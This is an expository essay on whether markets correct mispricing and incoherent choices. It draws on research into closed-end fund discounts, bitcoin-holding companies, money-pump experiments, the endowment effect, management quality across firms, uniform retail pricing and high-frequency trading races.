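Lee, Shleifer and Thaler (1991), in *Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle*, attribute closed-end fund discounts to the changing moods of individual investors, who own most of the funds' shares. If they are right, the discounts on different funds should move together, and promoters should launch new funds when existing ones sell at a premium or a small discount. Both predictions held. Discounts also narrowed when the shares of small companies did well, which fits the theory because individuals own many of those shares too.

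Jeffrey Pontiff asked in 1996 why arbitrageurs let the discounts persist. He found that prices were further from net asset value when a fund's portfolio was hard to copy, when the fund was small or paid low dividends, and when interest rates were high. All of these make arbitrage more costly, and together they explained about a quarter of the differences in mispricing between funds.

Closed-end funds may not be mispriced, because a buyer of the fund has to pay its manager's fees. Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100 and each year, forever, pays 4 percent of their value to shareholders and 1 percent to its manager. If the manager has no skill, the shareholders get four fifths of the income, so their shares are worth 80. If the manager's skill adds 1 percent a year, the shares are worth 100, and if it adds 1.5 percent, they are worth about 114.

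Berk and Stanton build on this idea and argue that we should expect discounts to change when investors are rational and competitive. In their account, investors learn over time how good a manager is. A manager who proves skillful can demand higher pay or leave for a better job, while one who proves poor stays on. Buyers may therefore pay a premium for a promising new fund even though they know it will probably end up trading at a discount.

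This account explains the usual life of a fund better than the sentiment account does, because it doesn't assume that new buyers are fools each time. It is less good at explaining why the discounts on different funds move together. In the example, the discount would shrink from 20 percent to 5 percent only if investors raised their estimate of the manager's contribution from nothing to about 0.8 percent a year. That could easily happen at one fund, but it is much harder to believe that investors would raise their estimates for dozens of unrelated managers in the same month, and do so when small companies' shares are rising. Fees and skill probably account for most of the average discount, and sentiment for a good part of its swings.

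Since the mid-1990s, some activist investors have bought shares in closed-end funds at a discount and then campaigned to make the funds pay out or redeem at net asset value, rather than wait for the discount to close. A successful campaign sets a date for the discount to end, which owners of twin shares didn't have.

### Bitcoin companies and private technology shares

Mispricing is even easier to measure in a fund that holds bitcoin than in one that holds a portfolio of shares, since anyone can look up bitcoin's price at any moment. The Grayscale Bitcoin Trust held bitcoin and did not redeem its shares. Its shares traded above the value of its bitcoin for years, then fell to a discount of almost 50 percent in December 2022. In January 2024 the trust became an exchange-traded fund, which lets large dealers swap its shares for the assets behind them, and the discount almost disappeared.

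Investors could then own bitcoin through cheap funds, but many still paid more to own it through companies. Strategy, an American software firm called MicroStrategy until 2025, has put most of its capital into bitcoin. In November 2024 its shares were worth about three times as much as its bitcoin, and a year later they were worth about the same. This comparison is rough, because lenders and preferred shareholders have first claim on the assets. The short seller James Chanos bought bitcoin and shorted Strategy in 2025, and closed the trade that November after most of the premium had gone.

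A premium like Strategy's can be partly justified by the share sales it makes possible. Suppose a company has 100 shares and 100 bitcoin, and each share trades for the price of 2 bitcoin. It sells 10 new shares and buys 20 bitcoin with the money. It now has 110 shares and 120 bitcoin, so each share has about 1.09 bitcoin behind it instead of 1. The gain comes from the new buyers, who paid the price of 2 bitcoin for each share and got about 1.09. A buyer who expects many more such sales may be right to pay a premium, but only if later buyers keep paying one too. The company is also supplying more of the overpriced share until demand runs out, which short sellers of Palm could not do.

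Premiums on funds that hold private companies have been even larger. Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund, listed in New York in March 2024 with stakes in companies that were then private, such as SpaceX and OpenAI. Within two weeks its shares traded at about 20 times the last published value of its assets, and for much of 2025 they still traded at more than twice that value. Asset value is a weaker benchmark for this fund because the published values are occasional estimates and few individuals had another way to buy such shares. A buyer could reasonably have thought the assets were worth twice the estimate, but 20 times is hard to justify.

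### Is a gap that nobody can exploit an inefficiency?

Many economists would say that most of these cases are consistent with market efficiency. Fama wrote in 1991 that a market is efficient if its pricing errors are no larger than the costs of finding and trading on them. Palm's price met this standard, since the cost of borrowing the shares offset the profit. It would also meet Rubinstein's "minimally rational" standard.

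Evidence supports this defense. Option prices removed nearly all the profit from shorting Palm, and discounts are larger where arbitrage costs more. When the twins announced a date for their merger, the profit opportunity disappeared almost at once. Professional traders seem to notice these gaps and close them when they safely can. Lamont made money from a few exceptions, but he and Thaler suspect that the sums available were small.

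But the defense covers only the people who might have corrected the price. Lamont and Thaler observe that if nobody could short a share, its price could rise to any height and the market would still count as efficient. They conclude that Palm offered no free lunch but that its price was badly wrong. The price fails even Black's generous test, which allows it to be off by a factor of up to 2. If 3Com's price was right and its other assets were worth only the $10 a share it held in cash and securities, Palm was worth at most $47 on a day when it closed at $95.

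It is harder to judge how far these cases generalize to other prices. Six small technology companies are a tiny part of the American stock market, and most shares are cheap to borrow. Lamont and Thaler reply that these should have been the easiest prices to get right, since anyone who could multiply by 1.5 could spot the error. If the market got these prices wrong, they see little reason to trust it on a harder question, such as whether all internet shares were too expensive in 1999. Their argument is persuasive for shares that are hard to value and risky to short, but less so for large, ordinary companies.

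People who overpay may lose money even if no arbitrageur can profit from them, but how much they lose depends mainly on when the gap closes. Someone who bought Palm at the end of its first day and held it until just before 3Com distributed its Palm shares lost 61 percent, while someone who held 3Com over the same period lost 17 percent. The owner of an overpriced twin share might hardly notice the loss. Suppose the cheaper twin yields 4 percent and the other costs 10 percent more for the same dividend, so it yields about 3.6 percent. If the gap never changes and both owners reinvest their dividends, it takes about 190 years for the owner of the expensive twin to have half as much money as the other.

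## Whether trading makes individuals more consistent

The owner of an overpriced twin share loses money so slowly that she may never notice. Quick, obvious losses might teach people more. To test whether losses change how people choose or only move their money to someone else, economists have taken money from people who make inconsistent choices and compared experienced traders with beginners.

### Preference reversals

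Most money-pump experiments use an inconsistency that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- Long shot: an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150.
- Safe bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 and 386 points. Many people say they would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Economists call this a preference reversal.

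*Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003) reviews the early experiments. When Lichtenstein and Slovic used real payoffs, people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 32 percent of responses, and did the opposite in only 5 percent. Carelessness alone would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the prize and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments in 1979 to discredit the finding, but they found that when real money was at stake, 70 percent of choices of the safe bet conflicted with the prices people gave.

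In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Lichtenstein tried a money pump on a student who preferred the safe bet but had priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. She sold him the long shot for 550, swapped it for the safe bet, and bought the safe bet back for 401, so he lost 149 points. He saw the problem at once and laughed, but he was reluctant to change his answers. He said that pricing the long shot at 399 would only make him "look rational," because he thought it was worth more than that.

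### Losing money to the experimenter

People who lose money repeatedly are quicker to change their answers. In Chu and Chu's experiment (1990, *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*), anyone whose choices conflicted with their prices, which is called a preference reversal, had to make a cycle of losing trades. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*) report that these people soon stopped making reversals and also avoided them with new pairs of bets.

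Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren tested whether the lesson carries over to decisions that nobody exploits. *Valuing Pathogenic Risk*, by Shogren, Stamland and colleagues, describes the experiment. Participants made two kinds of decision in each of 15 rounds. After the fifth round, a computer began to pump money from people who reversed their preferences in one kind of decision, but it did not exploit reversals in the other. In a comparison group that never faced a money pump, people reversed about a third of the time and did not improve. In the group that faced one, reversals in the unexploited decisions fell to about 20 percent after 11 rounds and 10 percent after 15. The effect was weaker when the unexploited decisions involved environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear, instead of money.

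Participants became more consistent by changing their prices rather than their choices, mostly by lowering their prices for long shots. They may have become more coherent, or just learned to price long shots lower. Loomes and colleagues cite a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren that fits the second explanation, because people who had lost money to money pumps also put lower values on unlikely prizes outside the paired bets. Explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples had similar effects, so people may not need to lose money to learn the lesson.

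The student's objection also applies here. If the long shot really was worth 550 points to him, a price of 399 would protect him from Lichtenstein's money pump but might lead him to sell the bet for less than it was worth.

### Why competition can protect inconsistent people

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about everyday markets from these experiments, because usually only con artists run such obvious money pumps there. People probably protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by making their preferences consistent.

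Competition among traders who try to exploit inconsistent people can also protect those people. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with.

Suppose Ann decides every Monday to save £100 until Christmas, and every Friday decides to spend it. If there is only one bank in town, it could charge her £5 each Monday to lock up the money and £5 each Friday to release it, so she would lose £10 a week. Now suppose several banks compete and the service costs them nothing to provide. They would undercut one another until the fee fell to zero. Ann would still change her mind every week, but she would no longer lose money by doing so.

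The proof assumes that no trader is powerful enough to set prices and that consumers' preferences are time-separable, which means that what they consume in one period doesn't change how much they value consumption in another. It allows consumers to change their plans over time and to be completely wrong about what they will do later.

Trading must also cost nothing, as Yariv and Laibson (2004) explain in an earlier version of the paper. If it costs a bank £1 to lock up money and £1 to release it, even competing banks will charge Ann £2 a week. But she will pay to lock up her money only if she wrongly expects to leave it there. With trading costs, exploiters can take money repeatedly only from people who misjudge their own future behavior.

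The theorem doesn't guarantee that inconsistent people do well. Ann may give in one Friday, spend the £100 and have nothing left at Christmas. The theorem also doesn't rule out losses for the trader who overrated his candidate's chances, because those losses depend on the election and so are not certain in advance.

The result weakens the case that competition makes people coherent. If competition among exploiters drives their profits to zero, inconsistent people don't suffer the losses that might have taught them to be consistent or driven them out of the market. The laboratory money pumps worked partly because the experimenter had no competitors.

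### What people learn from auctions

Even without a money pump, people can lose by paying too much or selling for too little. Loomes and colleagues tested whether people learn from such losses. In their experiment, 175 students traded in groups of five or seven. They traded a long shot, with a 19 percent chance of £18, and a safe bet, with an 81 percent chance of £4. The students bought and sold each bet in separate auctions of six rounds, in which the middle bid or asking price set the market price. At the end, they chose which bet they would rather play.

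In an auction like this, only some mistakes lose the bidder money. Suppose the price is £4 and a bet is worth £3 to a buyer. If he bids £5, he gets the bet, overpays by £1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If he bids £3.50, he has also bid too much, but he doesn't get the bet and loses nothing. So the market price can become accurate while many individual bids remain wrong.

At first, the students asked for more when selling a bet than they would pay to buy it. By the sixth round, the gap in market prices was too small to be statistically significant. But they reversed their preferences about as often as before:

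| Number of students who | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet but asked more for the long shot | 49 | 42 |
| Chose the long shot but asked more for the safe bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the safe bet but bid more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot but bid more for the safe bet | 10 | 12 |

By the end, fewer students made the usual reversal when selling, but more made the opposite one, so the total rose from 59 to 61. We would expect this if the students had learned to ask less for long shots without becoming more consistent.

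Even when buying and selling prices converge, people may only be copying the prices they see. Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knetsch, Tang and Thaler auctioned coffee mugs to groups of ten. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, buyers gradually bid more and sellers asked for less. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it, buyers bid less and sellers asked for more. If practice had shown people what the mugs were worth to them, the gap should have narrowed under both rules. Loomes and colleagues used the middle price to avoid this problem.

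### Experienced dealers and the endowment effect

The gap between buying and selling prices is one sign of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it. A simpler test is to randomly give half of a group mugs and the other half chocolate bars, then let them swap. If 60 percent prefer mugs, then 60 percent of those with chocolate and 40 percent of those with mugs should swap. That is half of the group, but in most experiments far fewer people swap.

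In 2003 the economist John List tested whether people at a sportscard market were reluctant to swap collectors' items, and found no reluctance among the most experienced dealers. In 2004 he repeated the test with mugs and chocolate bars. Only people who traded 11 or more times a month were less reluctant to swap. This suggests that the habits of sportscard dealers can carry over to other goods, though they seem to take a lot of trading to develop.

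What the dealers learned is less clear. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, conjecture that uncertainty about the trade itself matters more than uncertainty about which good to choose. For example, someone might like a mug slightly better than her chocolate but suspect that a stranger who offers to swap is cheating her. A dealer who has made hundreds of swaps has less reason to worry. On this view, experience makes people more comfortable with trading but need not make their preferences more coherent.

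Other evidence suggests that the dealers had not become coherent in general. List found in 2002 that professional sportscard dealers sometimes violate dominance by making a mistake called "more is less." For example, a dealer might offer less for ten good cards and three poor ones than for the ten good cards alone. Dealers handle sets of cards all the time, so if trading corrected every mistake that could cost them money, it should have corrected this one.

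### A field experiment with children

Experienced dealers may have been different before they began to trade. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tried to separate the effects of experience from those of selection by drawing children into a market. They recruited 277 young people aged 6 to 17 at an American shopping mall, some of whom had come for a sportscard show. On each of 11 sheets, the children chose one combination of juice boxes and bags of chips.

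Suppose a child picks 2 juices and 2 bags of chips when she could have had 4 juices and no chips. On another sheet, she picks the 4 juices although she could have had 3 juices and 2 bags. The second choice contradicts the first, because 3 juices and 2 bags is better than the 2 juices and 2 bags she chose over 4 juices. If a child's choices contain no such contradictions, she acts as if she were maximizing a utility function.

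Across both rounds of the experiment, 66 percent of the children who took part in the sportscard market were fully consistent, compared with 34 percent of the others. Selection alone could explain this difference. Suppose half of 1,000 beginners are consistent, nobody learns to be more consistent, and 20 percent of the consistent ones stay in the market but only 10 percent of the others do. The market then has 100 consistent traders and 50 inconsistent ones, so two thirds are consistent.

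To test for learning, List and Millimet gave about $25 worth of sportscards and memorabilia to some of the children who were at the mall but had not come to trade, and told them that dealers at the show would be interested. Whether a child got the gift depended on the hour of the visit. Seven months later, the researchers tested the children who returned, using gum and candy bars instead. The 40 who had received the gift and traded made 2.85 inconsistent choices on average, while 23 who had received no gift and stayed out of the market made 3.78.

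This difference is not statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from slightly more inconsistent choices to almost three fewer. The comparison also leaves out eight children who received no gift but joined the market anyway. If children who join on their own tend to be more consistent, leaving them out makes trading look more helpful than it was. Only 104 of the original 277 children returned.

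After adjusting for such problems, List and Millimet conclude that market experience makes children more consistent. The published version of *The Market*, with more than 800 subjects, reaches the same conclusion. This is the best evidence for a general gain in coherence, because the children traded sportscards but showed the improvement when choosing snacks. However, the simple comparison between children with and without the gift is too imprecise to be conclusive.

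List and Millimet also ran markets in which every buyer was an inexperienced child whose choices had been inconsistent. After a few rounds, prices were close to what standard theory predicts, and buyers and sellers together captured most of the possible gains from trade. But sellers got the larger share of those gains, whereas experienced and consistent children got a more equal share. Inconsistent buyers may therefore lose out through their mistakes without making the market less efficient, though inexperience alone could explain their poor bargains.

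### Professional traders

In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) found that traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, showed more myopic loss aversion than students did. If trading corrected people's biases in general, the traders should have shown less.

People with myopic loss aversion are especially sensitive to losses and check for them too often. Suppose a loss hurts someone 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases him, and he can bet on a fair coin to win £200 or lose £100. If he judges one bet alone, it is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25 to him, so he refuses it. If he judges two such bets together, they are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = 25, so he accepts the pair. He therefore takes less risk on the same bets if he checks his results after each one.

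Haigh and List found that both groups behaved this way, the traders more so. The experiment doesn't show whether trading made them more loss-averse or attracted people who already were. Traders' work may also reward the habit. A trader whose firm will close his account after a bad week has good reason to care about short-term losses, and may react the same way in an experiment. But the bias also appears outside the laboratory, according to *Myopic Loss Aversion*, an article on a field experiment with professional traders.

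Another bias is taking more risk after losing money, which Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found in the trades of 426 people who dealt in Treasury bond futures on their own accounts in Chicago in 1998. According to the CFA Institute (2005), each of these traders had been active on at least 100 days that year and made at least 1,500 trades. They had ample practice and a strong incentive to learn, but they still let earlier losses affect how much risk they took.

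### Telling learning from selection

These experiments are easier to reconcile if people mostly learn rules for particular situations. Sports card dealers get used to swapping goods, and people who have lost money on long shots price them lower. Futures traders may learn to watch short-term losses closely, which could make them less consistent when an experimenter offers them a series of bets.

A better experiment would begin with people who want to trade but never have, and test their consistency on tasks unrelated to trading. The researchers would give a random half of them money and access to a market, and retest everyone a year or more later, including those who had quit or lost everything. If the whole group with market access improved more than the other group, trading would have made people more consistent. If only those still trading looked more consistent, and they had been just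 as consistent at the start, the market would have selected them without changing them.

The retest would also need tasks in which a learned rule and coherent preferences lead to different answers. For example, some people prefer a long shot to a safe bet. If they have only learned to put low prices on long shots, they will choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet. A researcher who counted only the usual kind of reversal would miss this and conclude that the market had made them consistent.

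## Whether competition removes badly run firms

Alchian and Friedman were writing about firms, which are easier to follow than individual traders because governments record what factories make and when they close. Factories making the same product differ enormously in how well they make it. If competition worked quickly and thoroughly, they should be about equally good at it.

### How much rival factories differ

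Economists usually compare factories by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs they can measure. If a plant makes output Y from capital K, labor L and materials M, its productivity is

A = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

where the exponents reflect how strongly output responds to each input.

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) compares plants within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above 5 in China and India.

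Some of this spread may come from poor measurement. If one furniture factory hires better carpenters and a researcher counts only the number of workers, the carpenters' skill appears as higher productivity. The factory may pay so much for that skill that it earns no more than its rivals. Syverson says productivity is in some ways "a measure of our ignorance", because it includes whatever part of output the measured inputs don't explain.

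Productivity differences between plants persist, but they shrink over time. Each year a plant keeps roughly 60 to 80 percent of its advantage, measured in logarithms. At that rate, a plant that began 92 percent ahead would be between 5 and 24 percent ahead after five years. Measurement errors that vary from year to year make advantages look shorter-lived than they are. But to the extent that advantages really do fade, selection is weaker, because it depends on productive firms staying productive.

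Friedman was right that competition removes weak firms more often than strong ones. Syverson reports that in virtually every country, period and industry economists have examined, more productive businesses are more likely to survive. But at any given time, many weak firms are still in business.

### Efficient plants and profitable plants

Most surveys record a factory's revenue but not how many units it sold, so a plant that charges high prices can look efficient. Suppose two concrete plants each spend 700 a day on the same inputs. The first makes 100 loads and sells them at 9 each, for a profit of 200. The second makes 80 loads but has no competitor nearby, so it sells them at 12 each, for a profit of 260. Measured by revenue, the second plant is about 7 percent more productive, although the first makes 25 percent more concrete. If both had to pay an extra 230 a day, only the first would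 lose money.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so their revenue understated their advantage. Both efficiency and strong demand affected whether a plant survived. Earlier studies did not separate the two, so they understated the importance of each.

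This finding supports Friedman in one way, because efficiency matters more for survival than economists had thought. It also makes it harder to tell why a plant survived, since the profit that keeps it open can come from its location or its customers' loyalty. The owner of the second concrete plant could run it badly for years without risk of closure, as long as nobody opened another one nearby.

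### Competition and management

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) assessed management more directly in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*. They surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and promoting people on merit. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive, but many firms were extremely badly managed.

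Firms that reported five or more competitors scored 0.14 standard deviations higher for management than firms that reported fewer. That is enough to move a typical firm from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Scores were also higher in industries with more imports or lower profit margins. Bloom and Van Reenen could not vary competition experimentally, but they think their figures probably understate its effect, because good managers raise profits, which makes their industry look less competitive than it is.

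Inheritance had a larger effect than the number of competitors. Family firms whose chief executive had inherited the job as eldest son scored 0.32 standard deviations lower than other firms. Weak competition and inheritance by eldest sons together accounted for about half of the worst-managed firms. A family may enjoy running the company that bears its name enough to accept a lower income. Such a family can be coherent, like the shopkeeper who would rather fish, and its firm can last as long as it covers its costs.

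Competition could raise management scores by closing badly managed firms or by making managers work harder. If it closed the worst firms, scores should be less spread out in competitive industries. Bloom and Van Reenen found that they were, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Managers facing more competition did not work significantly longer hours either, though hours are a poor measure of effort. The survey is therefore good evidence that management is better in competitive industries, but it only weakly supports the closure of bad firms as the reason.

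### Plants that close and plants that change hands

Using more recent US Census Bureau data on about 32,000 American factories in each survey round, Sadun, Schuh and colleagues (2025) found in *Management and Firm Dynamism* that well-managed firms opened and bought more plants over the next five years. Among firms that survived those years, the well-managed ones also closed and sold a larger share of their plants. When firms that disappeared are included, badly managed plants are still more likely to close overall. But some closures happen because a good manager tried something and stopped when it didn't work, so a closure is not always a sign of bad management.

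A badly run plant may get a new owner instead of closing. When a well-managed firm took over a plant, the plant's management, productivity and sales tended to improve.

Sadun and colleagues then fitted a model to these data to estimate the effects of competition. When they weakened competition in the model by making customers less sensitive to price, total output fell by 10 percent, because badly managed plants closed more slowly and well-managed ones grew more slowly. Tougher competition also led plants to invest more in management. Beyond a certain point, more competition no longer raised the average plant's management score, but it still moved workers toward better-managed plants.

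These are simulations, and the model assumes that better management raises productivity and that owners can close plants that aren't worth keeping. So they are more useful for judging how large the effect might be than for testing whether it exists. Sadun and colleagues say that direct evidence on how changes in competition affect management would be valuable.

### A trial in Indian textile firms

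Bad management may hurt profits less than it seems to. Bloom and Van Reenen point out that better practices can raise productivity without raising profits if they cost too much to introduce, and that the best practices may differ from firm to firm. For example, a factory with unskilled workers doing similar jobs may gain little from detailed appraisals. A survey can't rule this out, because the firms that adopt a practice may be the ones that benefit most from it.

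Bloom, Eifert and colleagues dealt with much of this problem in an experiment reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that did not get it. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and the plants held less inventory. Within three years the firms that received the consulting had also opened more plants.

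Firms received the consulting for free, but it would probably have been worth buying. According to PEDL (2017), a research program on private firms in poorer countries, it cost about $250,000 and raised a typical firm's profits by $325,000 in the first year. At that rate it would have paid for itself in about nine months. These figures may leave out the value of the owners' time, but that would have to be very large to cancel the gain, especially if the gain continued.

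Bloom and colleagues conclude that the owners had not adopted the management practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. An owner who wrongly thinks a practice would be unprofitable can still be coherent, as can a trader with inaccurate beliefs.

The badly managed firms had survived competition because the better ones could not easily expand. Their directors' limited time restricted how many plants they could run. Winter's condition that profitable firms expand was therefore not met.

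Rivals could still have copied the new practices. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned nine years after the experiment and found that few practices had spread between firms, although many had spread to other plants within the same firm. The plants that received consulting had dropped about half of the practices they adopted but were still much better managed than the comparison plants. An earlier version of the follow-up (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the plants that received consulting also still performed better.

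Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that directors lacked time. Some of the abandoned practices may not have been worth the directors' attention. But a manager's departure doesn't by itself make a practice less profitable, and losing good habits this way is the opposite of the steady inheritance that Alchian's comparison with biology requires. Nine years of competition had not closed the gap through imitation or removed all the firms that lagged behind.

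### One price for every store

Large American retailers employ professional managers and have detailed sales records, so ignorance can't easily explain poor pricing. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, studied the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even when some had poor customers and many competitors and others had rich customers and few competitors.

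A store should charge more where customers are less sensitive to price. If a 1 percent price rise reduces sales by *e* percent, and *e* is greater than 1, the most profitable price is

price = cost × e / (e − 1)

In a typical chain, the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is about 2.22 at stores where customers are less sensitive to price and 2.81 at stores where they are more sensitive. For a product that costs the chain $1, the most profitable prices are therefore about $1.82 and $1.55, a difference of 17 percent. The prices chains actually charged differed by an average of 0.4 percent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 percent of its revenue, by setting the most profitable price in each store.

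The chains did much better at setting their overall price level than at varying prices between stores. Chains with less price-sensitive customers charged more than other chains, by about 83 percent of the amount the formula predicts. Between stores in the same chain, the price differences were only 9 percent of the predicted amount. Someone who compared only the chains' average prices would conclude that they were close to maximizing profit, and would miss the profit they lost by varying prices too little between stores.

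DellaVigna and Gentzkow test several reasons why uniform prices might be more profitable than they look:

- Costs might differ between stores, but the available evidence suggests that these differences are small.
- Manufacturers might insist on uniform prices, but chains price their own brands in the same way.
- Shoppers might stock up during sales, which would make them look more sensitive to price than they are, but quarterly data give similar results.

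They also examined 114 stores that moved from one chain to another. These stores quickly switched to their new owner's prices, and customers responded to these lasting price changes in line with the weekly estimates.

Other costs of varying prices between branches are harder to measure. Customers who find the same soup cheaper at another branch may feel cheated and shop elsewhere for years. Uniform prices might also help chains avoid price wars in individual towns. When explaining uniform pricing, managers and consultants most often mentioned managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more, but they don't claim to have settled the question. The $16.1 million is best read as the cost of uniform pricing before subtracting the value of any customer goodwill it earns.

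Newer work suggests that uniform pricing is less universal than this. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, find that its extent varies between products in the same food category. That counts against the idea that chains are unable to set local prices, though they may find doing so worthwhile only for some products.

Even if uniform pricing is a mistake, competition may do little to remove it while most chains make it. A chain that priced each store separately would probably gain on the others only slowly.

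### Teams that cannot go out of business

Economists have made similar criticisms of professional American football teams, which have an unusually clear goal. In 2006, David Romer examined decisions on fourth down, when a team has one last attempt to advance the ball far enough to keep it and must choose between trying and kicking the ball away. In 2013, Cade Massey and Richard Thaler studied how teams trade the right to choose new players early in the annual draft. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite that paper as an example of research on firms that depart from profit maximization.

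Here too, the calculation may leave out a risk that someone faces. Suppose a team has a 52 percent chance of winning the game if it tries to convert on fourth down and a 50 percent chance if it kicks. If the owner would fire the coach for a failed attempt but not for a conventional kick, the coach may sensibly kick. The team then wins less often, even though the coach is acting coherently.

Football can't show whether competition removes badly run organizations, because a team that loses most of its games is still in the league next season. If teams make better decisions over time, it must be because coaches learn or copy successful rivals, or because owners hire different people.

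## Whether automated trading brought prices closer to theory

Habit and fear of blame may explain many of the mistakes that shop managers and football coaches make. Trading programs have neither, and since the 1990s they have taken over much of the trading in shares and currencies. If human slowness and error were the main reasons real markets didn't match textbook theory, automation should have removed most of the difference.

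Whether automated trading brought prices closer to theory depends on what we measure. When news raises a share's value from 100 to 101, the price may take an hour or a thousandth of a second to move, and automation clearly affects that speed. Automation can also make related prices agree, so that two funds holding the same shares trade at the same price. The evidence that it has brought prices closer to fundamental value is the weakest. Prices can adjust quickly and agree with each other but still be far from fundamental value, as they would be if both funds traded at 100 when the shares they held were worth 60.

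### Currencies and shares

If a euro costs 1.20 dollars and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 132 yen. When it costs 132.10 yen, a trader can change dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars, and gain about $760 on every $1 million. This is called triangular arbitrage. It works like a money pump, except that the losses fall on several people who each quoted one of the three prices and who may each be coherent.

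Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) studied these three currency pairs in *Rise of the Machines*, using records that identify which trades came from computers. They found that automated trading made triangular arbitrage opportunities rarer, mainly because computers quickly accepted quotes that were inconsistent with the other rates. It also became harder to predict an exchange rate from its own movements a moment earlier. But in a 2012 version of the paper, covering 2003 to 2007, they reported that trades started by people still explained more of the variation in exchange rates than trades started by computers.

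High-frequency traders, whose computers can trade many times a second, also seem to make share prices more accurate over short periods. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that these traders tend to buy before lasting price rises and trade against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. A later study, summarized by Imperial College London, attributes to them 60 to 80 percent of price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. But in the 2014 study their trades predicted price changes only a few seconds ahead, and reacting to news slightly early is very different from working out what a company is worth.

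### Anomalies that shrank

The best evidence of improvement over longer periods comes from stock-market anomalies, patterns that let investors earn more than standard models of risk can explain. For example, shares that have done well over the past year have tended to keep doing well for some months. In 2014 Tarun Chordia, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam and Qing Tong reported that average returns from trading on prominent anomalies had roughly halved since American exchanges began to quote prices in cents in 2001, a change that made trading cheaper.

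McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured the returns from trading on 97 published anomalies. Compared with returns in the original data, returns were 26 percent lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. They treat the 26 percent drop as the most that could be due to researchers mistaking chance patterns for real ones, and attribute the further drop after publication to investors who learned about the anomalies from the research.

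Automation explains only part of the fall in returns after publication, since investors could also trade on published findings by phoning a broker. On average, more than two fifths of the original return remained after publication. Returns were higher among shares that are risky or expensive to trade, as we would expect if the costs of arbitrage allow mispricing to persist. Some of the remaining return may also be fair compensation for risks that the models miss.

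### Races to be first

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) show in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that correlations between related prices hold over longer periods but still break down at the speeds at which computers trade. Their best-known example compares a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, which trades in Chicago, with a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. The two prices move together almost perfectly from minute to minute, but over a few milliseconds one often jumps before the other.

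The 2015 version reports that the typical gap between the two lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had made it harder to be the first to trade on a gap, but the typical profit per contract hardly changed.

Budish and his coauthors blame the rule that exchanges handle orders one at a time. Suppose a dealer is offering a share at 100 when news raises its value to 101. Ten firms see the news at the same moment, and whichever reaches the exchange first buys at 100 and gains 1. If an eleventh firm joins, each firm is less likely to be first, but the winner still gains 1. If the exchange instead collected orders for one second and filled them all at a single price, the firms would have to outbid one another, and the price would rise to nearly 101.

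In 2022, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill estimated the cost of these races. They used London Stock Exchange records that include failed orders, which let them see who lost each race as well as who won. Shares in each of the largest companies had about one race a minute, and races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. But they estimated that racing costs investors about 50 pence on every £10,000 they trade, or around $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide.

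This is a large sum to spend on a race, but the pricing errors that traders are racing to exploit are tiny. A price that is a few milliseconds out of date costs almost nothing to someone who holds the share for a year.

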